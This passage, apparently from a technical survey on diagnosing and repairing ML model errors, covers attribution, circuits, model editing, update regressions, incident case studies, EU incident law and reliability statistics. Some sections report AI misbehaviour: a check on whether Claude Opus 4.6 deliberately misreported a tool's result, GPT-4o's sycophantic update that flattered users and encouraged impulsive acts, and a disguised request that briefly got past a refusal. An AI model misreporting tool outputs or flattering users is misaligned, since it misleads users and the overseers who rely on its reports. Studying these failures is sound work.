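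Networks are rarely this simple. Suppose a detector's score is the larger of its evidence for a head (0.8) and its evidence for legs (0.7). A tiny change to the legs has no effect, so the method assigns all 0.8 to the head and nothing to the legs. Yet if a lamp post hid the head, the score would fall only to 0.7, an example of overdetermination within a single calculation. Attribution scores can help an engineer choose which edits to try, but the engineer still has to test those edits.

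### Why this word and not the right one

An engineer with a wrong answer usually wants to know why the model preferred it to the right one. Contrastive attribution addresses this directly. A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and the method divides the gap

logit of the wrong token − logit of the right token

among the words of the prompt. A gap of 1 makes the wrong token about 2.7 times as likely as the right one.

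Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried this on failures of small open models from the Qwen3 series. They worked in four steps:

1. Four language models each proposed the first wrong token in an answer, and people checked the proposals on which at least two agreed.
2. The researchers looked for a replacement token that would put the answer back on course.
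3. They kept the case only if the gap between the two tokens was larger than 1.
4. A program passed shares of the gap backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every word of the prompt had a positive or negative share.

Most failures dropped out before the last step.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Share with a usable pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
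| GAIA2 | Agent tasks with long records | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

The researchers excluded about two thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2 because they found no single replacement token that led to a correct answer. They made this rule strict on purpose, and a looser one would keep more cases. But when an error builds up over many steps, there is no single token to explain.

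Tan and colleagues analysed 57 of the remaining failures in detail, all from the three benchmarks with short prompts. The shares gave a visible clue in 34 of them. In one, the prompt asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, and the smallest model put a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" in the prompt had hardly counted against the comma in that model, though it clearly did in a larger one.

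For the other 23 failures, the researchers traced how the gap grew from layer to layer. This helped in some cases, but many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. In one, the model had written "1.4" as the start of the value of 1.0175 to the power of 20, then ranked 0 above the correct next digit, 1. Explaining this error would probably require following the arithmetic through individual neurons.

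Whether a clue is visible is partly a matter of judgement. Before discussing their definitions, two annotators agreed in 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases on how far the analysis had explained the failure. Afterwards, they agreed in 88% of a set of 34 EvalPlus cases.

There is better evidence that the shares identify words the error depended on. In all 60 failures, hiding the highest-scoring words one by one made the model replace the wrong token, after 1.7 words on average. A plain gradient method needed 3.7 words and failed in two cases. But the new token could also be wrong, and hiding two well-chosen words might also change many correct answers to wrong ones.

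### From data to a causal graph

Forecasting models often use inputs that influence one another, such as rainfall and river level. An unusual value in one input then produces unusual values in others, and an attribution method may blame the wrong one. Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues (2024), in *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis*, propose a method called CD-RCA for this problem:

1. The engineer collects past cases, each with its inputs, the outcome and the model's error.
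2. An algorithm looks for patterns of dependence in these data and draws a causal graph, with arrows from each variable to the ones it seems to influence.
3. For each variable, the program fits an equation that predicts it from the variables with arrows pointing to it. Whatever the equation can't predict is the variable's own noise.
4. For the case under investigation, the program replaces the noise of some variables with typical values and recalculates how unusual the error is. The measure is −log p, where p is the probability of an error at least as large.
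5. Each variable receives a Shapley value, its average effect on this measure over all the orders in which the program could replace the variables.

Suppose only one error in 400 is as large as this one, which gives a measure of about 6. Replacing the noise in the rainfall reduces the measure to 2, replacing the noise in the river level reduces it to 5, and replacing both reduces it to 0. Replacing the rainfall noise therefore lowers the measure by 4 if the program does it first and by 5 if it does it second, so rainfall's Shapley value is the average, 4.5. The river level's is the remaining 1.5.

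Yokoyama and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with a known cause. They simulated three inputs and an outcome, with the first input affecting the outcome through the second, and added a large disturbance to the first input. Five existing methods almost never identified the first input as the cause, and most identified the second, which was the best predictor of the outcome. CD-RCA correctly gave the first input the highest value. However, the simulated data followed the kind of equations that CD-RCA assumes.

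In further simulations, Yokoyama and colleagues found two conditions under which the method may fail. One is a disturbance smaller than the ordinary noise. When the noise averaged 0.5, the method found 66% of disturbances of size 0.5 and 99% of those of size 0.9. Adding as many as three false arrows to the graph hardly changed these figures, but the researchers did not test missing or reversed arrows.

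The other condition is that the disturbed input has no causal effect on the outcome. This could be a serious weakness, because a model that has learned a shortcut relies on such an input. Yokoyama and colleagues found the problem while explaining unusual outcomes and expect it to apply to prediction errors as well. CD-RCA also assumes that no unrecorded variable influences several of the recorded ones.

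On real data, the true cause of an error is unknown. Yokoyama and colleagues applied CD-RCA to the five largest errors of a model that forecasts water flow into a dam in Hokkaido. CD-RCA attributed the errors mostly to soil water at two points upstream, which makes geographical sense. A much simpler method, which only checks how unusual each input is, ranked the same two points highest. Even if sudden rain upstream did cause the errors, that doesn't explain why the model forecasts poorly when there is sudden rain.

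### Features, circuits and interventions

Input tests do not examine the network's internals, which are hard to interpret because a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, avoid this problem by training a second network to imitate the neurons of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The second network has 30 million units, called features, and only a few of them are active at a time. The researchers read the passages of text in which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "Texas". Other researchers have begun to automate this labeling. In *ADAG* (2026), one language model proposes a description for a group of features and another scores it.

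The features active on one prompt form an attribution graph, which traces how the network got from the prompt to its answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) explains that the strength of each link between two features is the activity of the first multiplied by its influence on the second. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one computation.

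A graph of the imitation is only a hypothesis about the original model, so researchers test it by changing the original model's internal features. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph contained a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and switched on "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

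### A diagnosis of an invented answer

Lindsey and colleagues used the same approach on a factual error. When they asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image classification that he did not write. They wanted to know why it had named a paper instead of responding "I don't know."

The researchers began with simpler questions. They asked which sport Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays, and the model apologised and gave no answer. A group of "can't answer" features was active, as it seems to be by default whenever somebody asks the assistant a question. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed this group, and the model answered "Basketball". When they switched on the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport.

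Some of the same features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to answer. The diagnosis is that the suppressed features respond to a familiar name even when the model lacks the requested fact.

This is a good diagnosis by the standards of the field, because an intervention in the original model removed the error. But switching on the "unknown name" features during the Jordan question did not make the model decline to answer, although the explanation suggests it should have. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

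### Cases from 2026

Anthropic has since used attribution graphs to check a newer model before release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which a tool returned 492 for a math problem. The correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model had deliberately misreported the result.

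The graph suggested a simpler explanation, that the model had already computed 491 while processing the question and this stored answer outweighed the tool's result. Features for deception did become active after the model wrote 491, which Anthropic interprets as the model registering the discrepancy. Nobody could have distinguished these explanations from the output alone. However, Anthropic describes no intervention on the stored answer, so the evidence is weaker than in the Karpathy case.

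*CodeCircuit* (2026) reports an intervention on a language model that made an error while writing a binary search, a standard way to find an item in a sorted list. The model wrote "high = mid" instead of "high = mid - 1", which can make the program run forever. The researchers traced the error to one feature in the middle layers, which they interpreted as a habit of greedy matching. When they set this feature to zero, the model wrote the correct line.

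A successful intervention is not always good evidence for the diagnosis behind it. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that an intervention can reduce errors at one stage of a process even if that stage is not the only root cause. If the model only slightly preferred the wrong line, suppressing many other features might also have reversed that preference. Comparing the result with those of random interventions would help rule this out.

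In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu (2026) made such a comparison for a language model that had to detect hazards. The model's internal activity distinguished hazards from harmless cases almost perfectly, but the model detected only 47 hazards and missed 85. Adjusting the internal concepts corrected 17 of the misses but turned 25 correct detections into misses, which left 39 detections. Random adjustments did about as well. With another method, the researchers found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but adjusting them corrected no misses and undid no correct detections. Information can evidently be present inside a network without having much effect on its answers.

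### How much a circuit leaves out

Researchers often accept a circuit if it reproduces the model's answers when they disable the rest of the model. This test can mislead researchers about errors, because most of the answers are usually correct. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, therefore scored right and wrong answers separately.

One of the tasks Zhang and colleagues used was to complete sentences such as "Sara and Courtney went to the park, and Courtney gave a ball to". GPT-2 small nearly always preferred the right name. They tested one circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand and three that programs had found, replacing the activity of the rest of the network with averages.

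| How the circuit was found | Model's right answers reproduced | Model's wrong answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC program | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG program | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning program | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Only two names were possible answers, so a circuit that did not reproduce an error gave the right answer. The circuits explain how the model does the task, but most of the influences that caused its errors lie outside them.

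Errors also tend to be close calls, so any simplification of the network can change the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close correct answers, the difference shrank on several other tasks, but on this one it remained for every circuit. There were exceptions on other tasks, including one about computer code, where one circuit reproduced 69.4% of the wrong answers and 65.6% of the right ones.

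Zhang and colleagues found missing influences by searching for omitted parts that would restore the errors, and they added 63 of these parts to the handmade circuit. The model got 225 of 26,000 new sentences wrong. The expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of those errors, compared with 14.2% for the original circuit. Its agreement with the model on correct answers was only 0.41 percentage points lower. Adding random parts or shifting every answer towards the repeated name worked less well.

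Many circuit studies don't include this test. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026), for example, traced its circuits only on cases the model got right. Such circuits may be accurate, but an engineer can't assume they explain the failures.

Attribution graphs also have gaps. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of Anthropic's paper on the method, the largest imitation network matched the original model's most likely next token on only 50% of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues account for the difference on each prompt by adding "error nodes", which make the totals match but have no interpretation. Their graphs also take as given where the model directs its attention, so they can't explain an error that began there.

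A more basic problem is that a graph contains only active features, while some errors happen because a feature stayed inactive. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku began to answer a disguised request for dangerous instructions before stopping. The graph did not show why the features that normally produce a refusal had stayed inactive. Lindsey and colleagues had to compare this graph with the one for an undisguised request, which suggested that the model had not yet combined the dangerous topic with the request for instructions. When they switched on a feature for that combination, the model could refuse at once.

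A missed pedestrian may be the same kind of error. The engineer could compare the detector's activity on the original picture and on the version with the lighter coat, and look for features active only in the second.

### Whether the published cases are typical

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from cases they had learned something from, and they call the selection a biased sample. The Karpathy case therefore shows that such a diagnosis is possible, but not how often an engineer could get one for an arbitrary error.

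Measuring a method's success rate requires a set of errors chosen before anyone knows which ones the method can explain. Tan and colleagues started from ordinary benchmark failures and reported how many dropped out before the analysis, so their results are a better guide than the published successes. On three of their four benchmarks, about four in five failures dropped out. Their models were small, and other methods may do better, but the published successes should not be taken as typical.

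### How an error happens and where it came from

Even a complete account of the computation would not explain why training produced it. In the Karpathy case, features for a familiar name suppress the features for declining. Lindsey and colleagues say in general terms that this mechanism arises because the first stage of training rewards plausible guesses and later training teaches the model to decline. This doesn't explain why Karpathy's name activated the "known answer" features and the name of another researcher, Josh Batson, did not. Perhaps Karpathy's name was more common in the training text, but only an experiment with the data could confirm that.

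The same mechanism can have different origins. Suppose a feature that responds to dark vehicle panels suppresses the detector's evidence for a person. The training pictures that produced this feature may have been labelled badly or correctly, as with the dark bins and doorways, and the network's internals could look identical in both cases.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, try to connect the two kinds of explanation for models that process both images and text. Their method, MOSAIC, estimates how much each training example influenced an output, then divides that influence among internal features and the image regions where those features are active. To check that the features matter, they removed the 256 most influential ones from a model that answers questions about pictures, and 38.3% of its answers changed. Removing the 256 most active features changed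 only 8.3%.

These figures count all changed answers, including right ones that became wrong, so they don't measure how well the method diagnoses errors. But it could give an engineer a list of training pictures that contributed to the suspicious van feature. She could then check their labels and retrain without them to see whether the feature and the miss both disappear.

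## Whether a diagnosis leads to a fix that lasts

Suppose the engineer corrects the labels of the pictures behind the van feature and retrains the detector, and the new version finds the woman. This is weak evidence that the labels caused the error, because retraining with a new random seed alone might have had the same effect. The definition of a root cause requires more. The repair should remove the original error, remove similar errors from cases that nobody used to design it, and not replace them with new errors.

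In an invented example, a company tests its old detector on new pictures of 10,000 people. The detector misses 400 of them, including 150 of the 500 who wear dark clothing at dusk. The company suspects that the training data has too few dusk images. It retrains the detector in three ways, several times each, and averages the results.

| | Old detector | Retrained on the same data | With 5,000 random images added | With 5,000 dusk images added |
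|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in dark clothing at dusk (of 500) | 150 | 148 | 130 | 60 |
| Missed elsewhere (of 9,500) | 250 | 252 | 240 | 255 |
| Missed now, but found by the old detector | – | 70 | 75 | 85 |

The dusk images prevent 70 more misses in the target group than random images do, so the diagnosis was useful. The repaired detector also misses 85 people whom the old one found, but retraining on the original data alone causes 70 such misses, so most of this loss is not due to the added images. Few published experiments include all of these comparisons.

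### Adding data for a diagnosed weakness

Repairs work best when many errors share a cause. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building language-processing systems, gives the example of a term that a system always misses because its dictionary lacks it. Adding the term fixes every instance. Errors from new misspellings and very rare contexts have no common cause, and adding a special case for each one eventually makes the results worse elsewhere.

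*HiBug2* (2025) tested whether diagnosing a model's errors helps more than simply adding data. Its program finds groups of images on which a vision model does badly, then picks new training images from the worst groups. The researchers used it to repair three models, one each for classifying images, locating points on the body and detecting objects. On separate test images, all three models improved more with the targeted images than with randomly chosen ones, even where random images hardly helped.

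This is good evidence that knowing where a model fails helps in choosing training data. It is weaker evidence for any explanation of why the model fails there, because hard images may be more useful for training than easy ones regardless of what makes them hard.

Researchers use similar methods for language models. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) scores a model's weaknesses in mathematics by the operations each problem requires. Suppose a model gets 20% of all problems wrong, 30% of those that involve counting, and 55% of those that involve both counting and comparison. The first score is the 10-point increase for counting, and the second is the further 25-point increase when comparison is added. A third score identifies sets of three operations that are harder than their pairs would suggest. The method then draws more training problems from the weakest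 combinations.

In *Programming with Data* (2026), a program diagnoses each of a model's benchmark failures and writes new training examples to repair it, with more examples for subjects with more errors. The team mixes these with some of the original data, keeps the total volume the same, and retrains from the same starting model, so a gain can't come merely from training on more text. But a gain on the benchmark used to find the failures doesn't show that similar errors have been fixed too.

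A failed repair is hard to interpret. *RSIBench-Data* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that design training data, lists four possible reasons: the diagnosis was wrong, the new examples didn't show the intended behaviour, faulty examples got through the filter, or the format of the new examples didn't match the test. All four can lead to the same score, but each requires a different response. A team that gives up on its diagnosis after one failed repair may be abandoning a correct diagnosis.

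A stronger model is the other alternative to diagnosis. It may remove undiagnosed errors, as CoCa did on the hardest ImageNet images, but it may also learn the data's faults more thoroughly, as EVA-02 probably did with ImageNet's wrong labels. The *HiBug2* comparison did not include a stronger model, so it can't show whether diagnosis or a stronger model is the better purchase for a company with a fixed budget.

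### Editing the weights

Retraining a large language model to correct one fact takes a lot of computation, so some researchers change a few of its weights directly. The best-known method, ROME, treats one layer of the network as a lookup table. It calculates a change to the layer's weights that makes a chosen subject return a new answer while disturbing the other entries as little as possible.

Suppose a model wrongly places a company's head office in Leeds, and an engineer edits it to answer York. *SCAN* (2026), which presents a newer editing method, uses four measures of success:

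- Reliability is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the original question.
- Generality is the share of reworded questions that also get the new answer.
- Locality is how often the model's answers about unrelated facts, such as other companies' offices, stay the same.
- General ability is the model's performance on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Earlier studies of model editing reported average success rates of about 96%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that these rates were so high largely because of how researchers tested the edits. The usual test gives the model the earlier words of the correct answer as it predicts each next word, and stops the output where the correct answer ends. When edited models had to answer ordinary questions without this help, as they would in real use, the average success rate was 38.5%. It fell much further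 when the researchers made many edits one after another, as a company correcting errors every week would have to do.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes another lenient test, which counts an edit as successful if the model finds the new answer more likely than the old one. If the old answer, Leeds, has a probability of 0.01 and the new answer, York, has 0.02, the edit passes even if the model would answer Manchester. The researchers instead asked edited models to fact-check statements, and leading editing methods failed even on simple negations. A model may answer "York" when asked where the head office is and still agree that the head office is not in York.

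An edit that has changed what a model knows should also affect conclusions that depend on the edited fact. For example, the model should be able to name the river that flows past the head office. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) calls such generalisation "extremely poor" and attributes this to a lack of information. Many different models would answer "York" to the edited question, including some that place the office there in every context and some that have only memorised the reply. The edit doesn't specify which of these models the engineer wants, so the result depends on poorly understood quirks of the editing method.

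An edit can therefore remove one known error with little effort without removing related errors. Such an edit has not removed a root cause, by the definition of the term, even if it changed exactly the weights that produced the wrong word.

### What an update breaks

Researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as

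negative flip rate = Pr(new model wrong | old model right)

In the table above, the old detector found 9,600 people and the repaired one misses 85 of them, so the rate is 0.9%.

Overall accuracy can hide these flips. *MUSCLE* (2024) examined updates of language models, such as from Llama 1 to Llama 2, and found negative flip rates above 60% in some cases. Flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better, which is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose there are 100 questions on which exactly one of the two models is right. If the models are equally accurate overall, the update fixes 50 answers and breaks 50, but if the new model gets 60 more right in total, it fixes 80 and breaks 20. Flips were also common in summaries of conversations, because even a slightly lower score on a continuous scale counted as a flip.

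*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that adding new classes is the update most likely to make image classifiers fail on images they used to get right. If the company responded to the dusk miss by adding a class for people pushing bicycles, the detector might start to misclassify ordinary pedestrians. In extreme cases, the classifiers gave the new wrong answers high confidence, so a confidence threshold would not catch them. *FlipGuard* (2024) studied the same problem in language models after training on human preferences, and proposed limiting how much such training can change the model on questions it already answers correctly.

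*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested whether signals available when a model answers multiple-choice and mathematics questions could predict which answers an update would break. The researchers made the answers reproducible, so random word choice could not explain the changes. No signal worked across all the updates. A company therefore has to keep a large set of cases that the old model got right and rerun them after every repair.

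Developers can also train the new model to stay closer to the old one. *MUSCLE* did this with a small add-on to the new model, which kept most of the gain in performance. It reduced negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right, by up to about 40%, so most of them remained.

### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

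The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system alternately classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. Uber had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. When the system recognised the danger, it waited one second before acting, a delay that Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms. By then it was too late, and WLRN's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) adds that Uber had not designed the braking to avoid an imminent collision.

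The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road, not the wrong labels, as the probable cause. She was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle tests. METRO Magazine reported that Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking while its own system was driving. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, simulated 20 versions of the scene, and the factory systems avoided the collision in 17 of them.

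The investigation found causes in the software around the model and in the organisation. It did not explain why a network labelled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, but several repairs were possible without that explanation. Uber later ran the sensor recordings through revised software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber found that the new version would have classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact and started to brake more than four seconds before it. This is a counterfactual test on the original case, but Uber ran it itself, had changed several things at once, and tested the software on the scene that had prompted the changes.

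### Anthropic's three bugs

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had gotten worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, traced the complaints to three bugs in the software that runs the models.

The first bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers. A user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to get the same server again, so the errors repeatedly affected the same people. The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

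Engineers first noticed signs of the third bug in December 2024, when the software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. They added a workaround, and later concluded that parts of the calculation used mismatched numerical precision. These parts rounded numbers differently and so produced different results for which token was most probable. In late August 2025, the engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary.

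The workaround had also masked a deeper fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes it returned completely wrong results. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of speed.

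The engineers' first diagnosis correctly identified the precision mismatch as a cause of errors, but it was incomplete, and they removed a safeguard because of it. A team that keeps its old safeguard for a while after a repair, and records each time it intervenes, can find out whether the repair made the safeguard unnecessary.

All three causes lay outside the weights, so a search through training data or internal features would have found nothing. Comparing platforms was more informative, because the second and third bugs did not affect the same models on other companies' platforms, which pointed to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic said its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because the models often recover from isolated mistakes, and that its privacy rules had limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to see. It could not reproduce the third bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew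 the change there as a precaution.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt two days later and then restored the previous version of the model.

OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, but it says only that each "may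 have played a part".

Restoring the old model removed the behaviour but did not test this explanation, because it undid all the changes at once. To find out which changes mattered, OpenAI would have had to train models with different combinations of them. The three changes it names make eight combinations, and each may need several training runs. These runs would cost far more than a rollback, but a company that wants to reintroduce the useful changes has a reason to pay for at least some of them.

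The account is more definite about the organisational causes than the technical ones. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its scores were good and users in a small trial liked it. The company has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release. Neither measure depends on knowing which reward signal was to blame.

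### What the law requires after an incident

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to investigate and report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights. A provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

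After reporting, the provider must "perform the necessary investigations" without delay, including a risk assessment and corrective action. While investigating, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes unless it tells the authorities first. Engineers can avoid this problem by retraining or editing a copy of the model for their tests.

These duties have little practical effect yet. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then generally comes under the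 rules only if its design later changes significantly. Cars have their own approval laws, so Article 73 would not directly cover the dusk case.

Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and the measures they take in response. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

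For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Other serious incidents come under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021 and requires manufacturers to investigate them, assess the risk and send the authorities a final report with their conclusions.

Neither law explicitly requires anyone to find the cause of a single output. The causal link in Article 73 is between the AI system and the harm. A hospital's records might show that a model missed a tumour and that this delayed the patient's treatment, which would establish the link without explaining the miss. The duty to investigate goes further, but the text doesn't specify how far. An authority could reasonably expect a manufacturer to check for software faults and for similar misses, and might still accept a new safeguard as corrective action if the miss remained unexplained.

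The medical rules also require manufacturers to count less serious incidents and report any statistically significant increase that could change the balance between a device's benefits and risks, even when they can't explain any of the individual cases.

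## How assumptions about causes change estimates of risk

The medical rules require manufacturers to count errors. After each repair, a manufacturer has to decide which old errors still belong in the count, based on what it believes caused them.

Suppose a company tests its detector on 10,000 independent pictures of pedestrians and the detector misses three. The observed rate is 3 in 10,000, but a worse detector could have had a lucky test. The company therefore looks for the miss rate p at which three or fewer misses would happen only 5% of the time:

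Σ C(10,000, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(10,000 − i) = 0.05, summed over i = 0, 1, 2, 3

Here C(10,000, i) is the number of ways to choose i pictures out of 10,000. The solution is 7.75 in 10,000, so the company can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher. If the detector had missed nobody, the same calculation would give 3.0 in 10,000. The method dates from 1934, and *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) still uses it for pass/fail tests of AI agents.

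### Counting repaired failures as zero

Suppose the team finds a cause for each miss, retrains the detector and declares all three fixed. If it deletes the misses from the record but keeps the 10,000 trials, the upper bound falls from 7.75 to 3.0 in 10,000, even though nobody has tested the retrained detector on new pictures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) objects to this practice because the old passes are evidence about "a system that no longer exists."

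The calculation would be wrong even if all three repairs were perfect. The team chose which failures to delete after seeing them, so the count was certain to be zero. A detector with 45 misses would get the same bound of 3.0 after 45 repairs.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied when to stop testing software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The software had to fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Showing this with 99% confidence required 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. If the software failed, engineers had to repair it before the next test. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This ignores the earlier failure, although it seems strict because it also gives no credit for earlier successes. Software with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000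 demands passes such a test about one time in 100, so it would eventually pass even if the repairs never improved it.

Littlewood and Wright kept the failure in the count instead. One failure raises the required total to 6,636 demands, so software that failed on its 1,000th demand needs about 5,600 more without a failure, while software that failed near the end of the first test needs only about 2,000 more. By the same reasoning, the detector with three misses would need about 15,900 further pictures without a miss to justify a bound of 3.0 in 10,000, compared with 10,000 if the count restarted from zero.

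This rule gives no credit for a repair, even a perfect one, because nobody knows how much of the failure rate came from the removed fault. According to Littlewood and Wright, the little evidence available suggests that individual faults' shares of the failure rate differ by several orders of magnitude and can be very small. A stricter rule is possible, because this one assumes that repairs never make the software worse. That assumption is optimistic for a retrained network, which often gets some cases wrong that it used to get right.

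### When the old record still counts

Conservative Bayesian inference can be used to judge how strongly a system's old record counts as evidence after a change. Ordinary Bayesian methods require an assessor to state in advance how probable every possible failure rate is, while the conservative version requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. The assessor then considers every distribution that fits these beliefs and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives.

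Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, apply this to the old and new versions of a system. The central belief is φ, the probability that the new version is no worse than the old. They argue that the record of similar changes should limit φ. For example, if 10 of a company's last 100 repairs made the system less reliable, φ should be about 0.9.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, add the condition that φ must hold however good the old version really was. If the old version has a very long record without failures, the guaranteed confidence that the new version's failure rate is at most r is

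φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − r)ⁿ]

Here n is the number of tests the new version has passed without a failure, and ε is the stricter failure rate its developers aimed for. Before any tests, the formula gives φ, so a team with a φ of 0.9 can't claim more than 90% confidence from the old record alone, however long it is. If r is 3 in 10,000 and ε is 1 in 10,000, the team reaches 95% confidence after about 3,700 tests without a failure, compared with about 10,000 under the ordinary bound.

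The formula doesn't cover the detector with three misses, because it assumes that the old version never failed. Salako and colleagues found that without the extra condition, more good experience with the old version could eventually lower the guaranteed confidence in the new one, because their assumptions then allowed the new version to be poor in exactly the cases where the old one was excellent.

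The condition is plausible when engineers add an independent monitor that can brake the car. The new system then fails only where the old one would also have failed, apart from rare cases where the monitor itself causes a failure. The condition is much less plausible for retraining. The repaired detector in the earlier example missed 85 people whom the old one had found. An old system's record is therefore better evidence for the safety of that system with an added safeguard than for the safety of a retrained version, even if the retraining followed a correct diagnosis.

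A fault in ordinary software is the easiest case. If the team fixes the routine that resizes images without changing the weights, it can rerun the system on all 10,000 pictures and check every output that changes. Unless someone tuned the fix to those pictures, the rerun is a fair test of the repaired system, and the team can stop counting any miss that disappears.

Knowing more about a failure can also lower confidence. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a car should intervene, and that can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Suppose the monitor has run long enough without a failure to reach 95% confidence and then fails once. If the log records only that it failed, enough further runs without a failure will restore the confidence. If the log records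 a missed danger, a sceptical assessor could believe that a good monitor almost never makes that mistake, so one miss is conclusive evidence that the monitor is bad. No number of successful runs would then restore the confidence, unless the assessor has evidence that even good monitors make each kind of mistake at some minimum rate. Salako and Muhammad conclude that using a log without failure types can make a claim dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

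### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Even after perfect repairs, a system can fail in ways that its tests never revealed. The Good–Turing estimate gives the likely share of such failures:

chance that the next trial shows a new kind of failure ≈ N₁ / n

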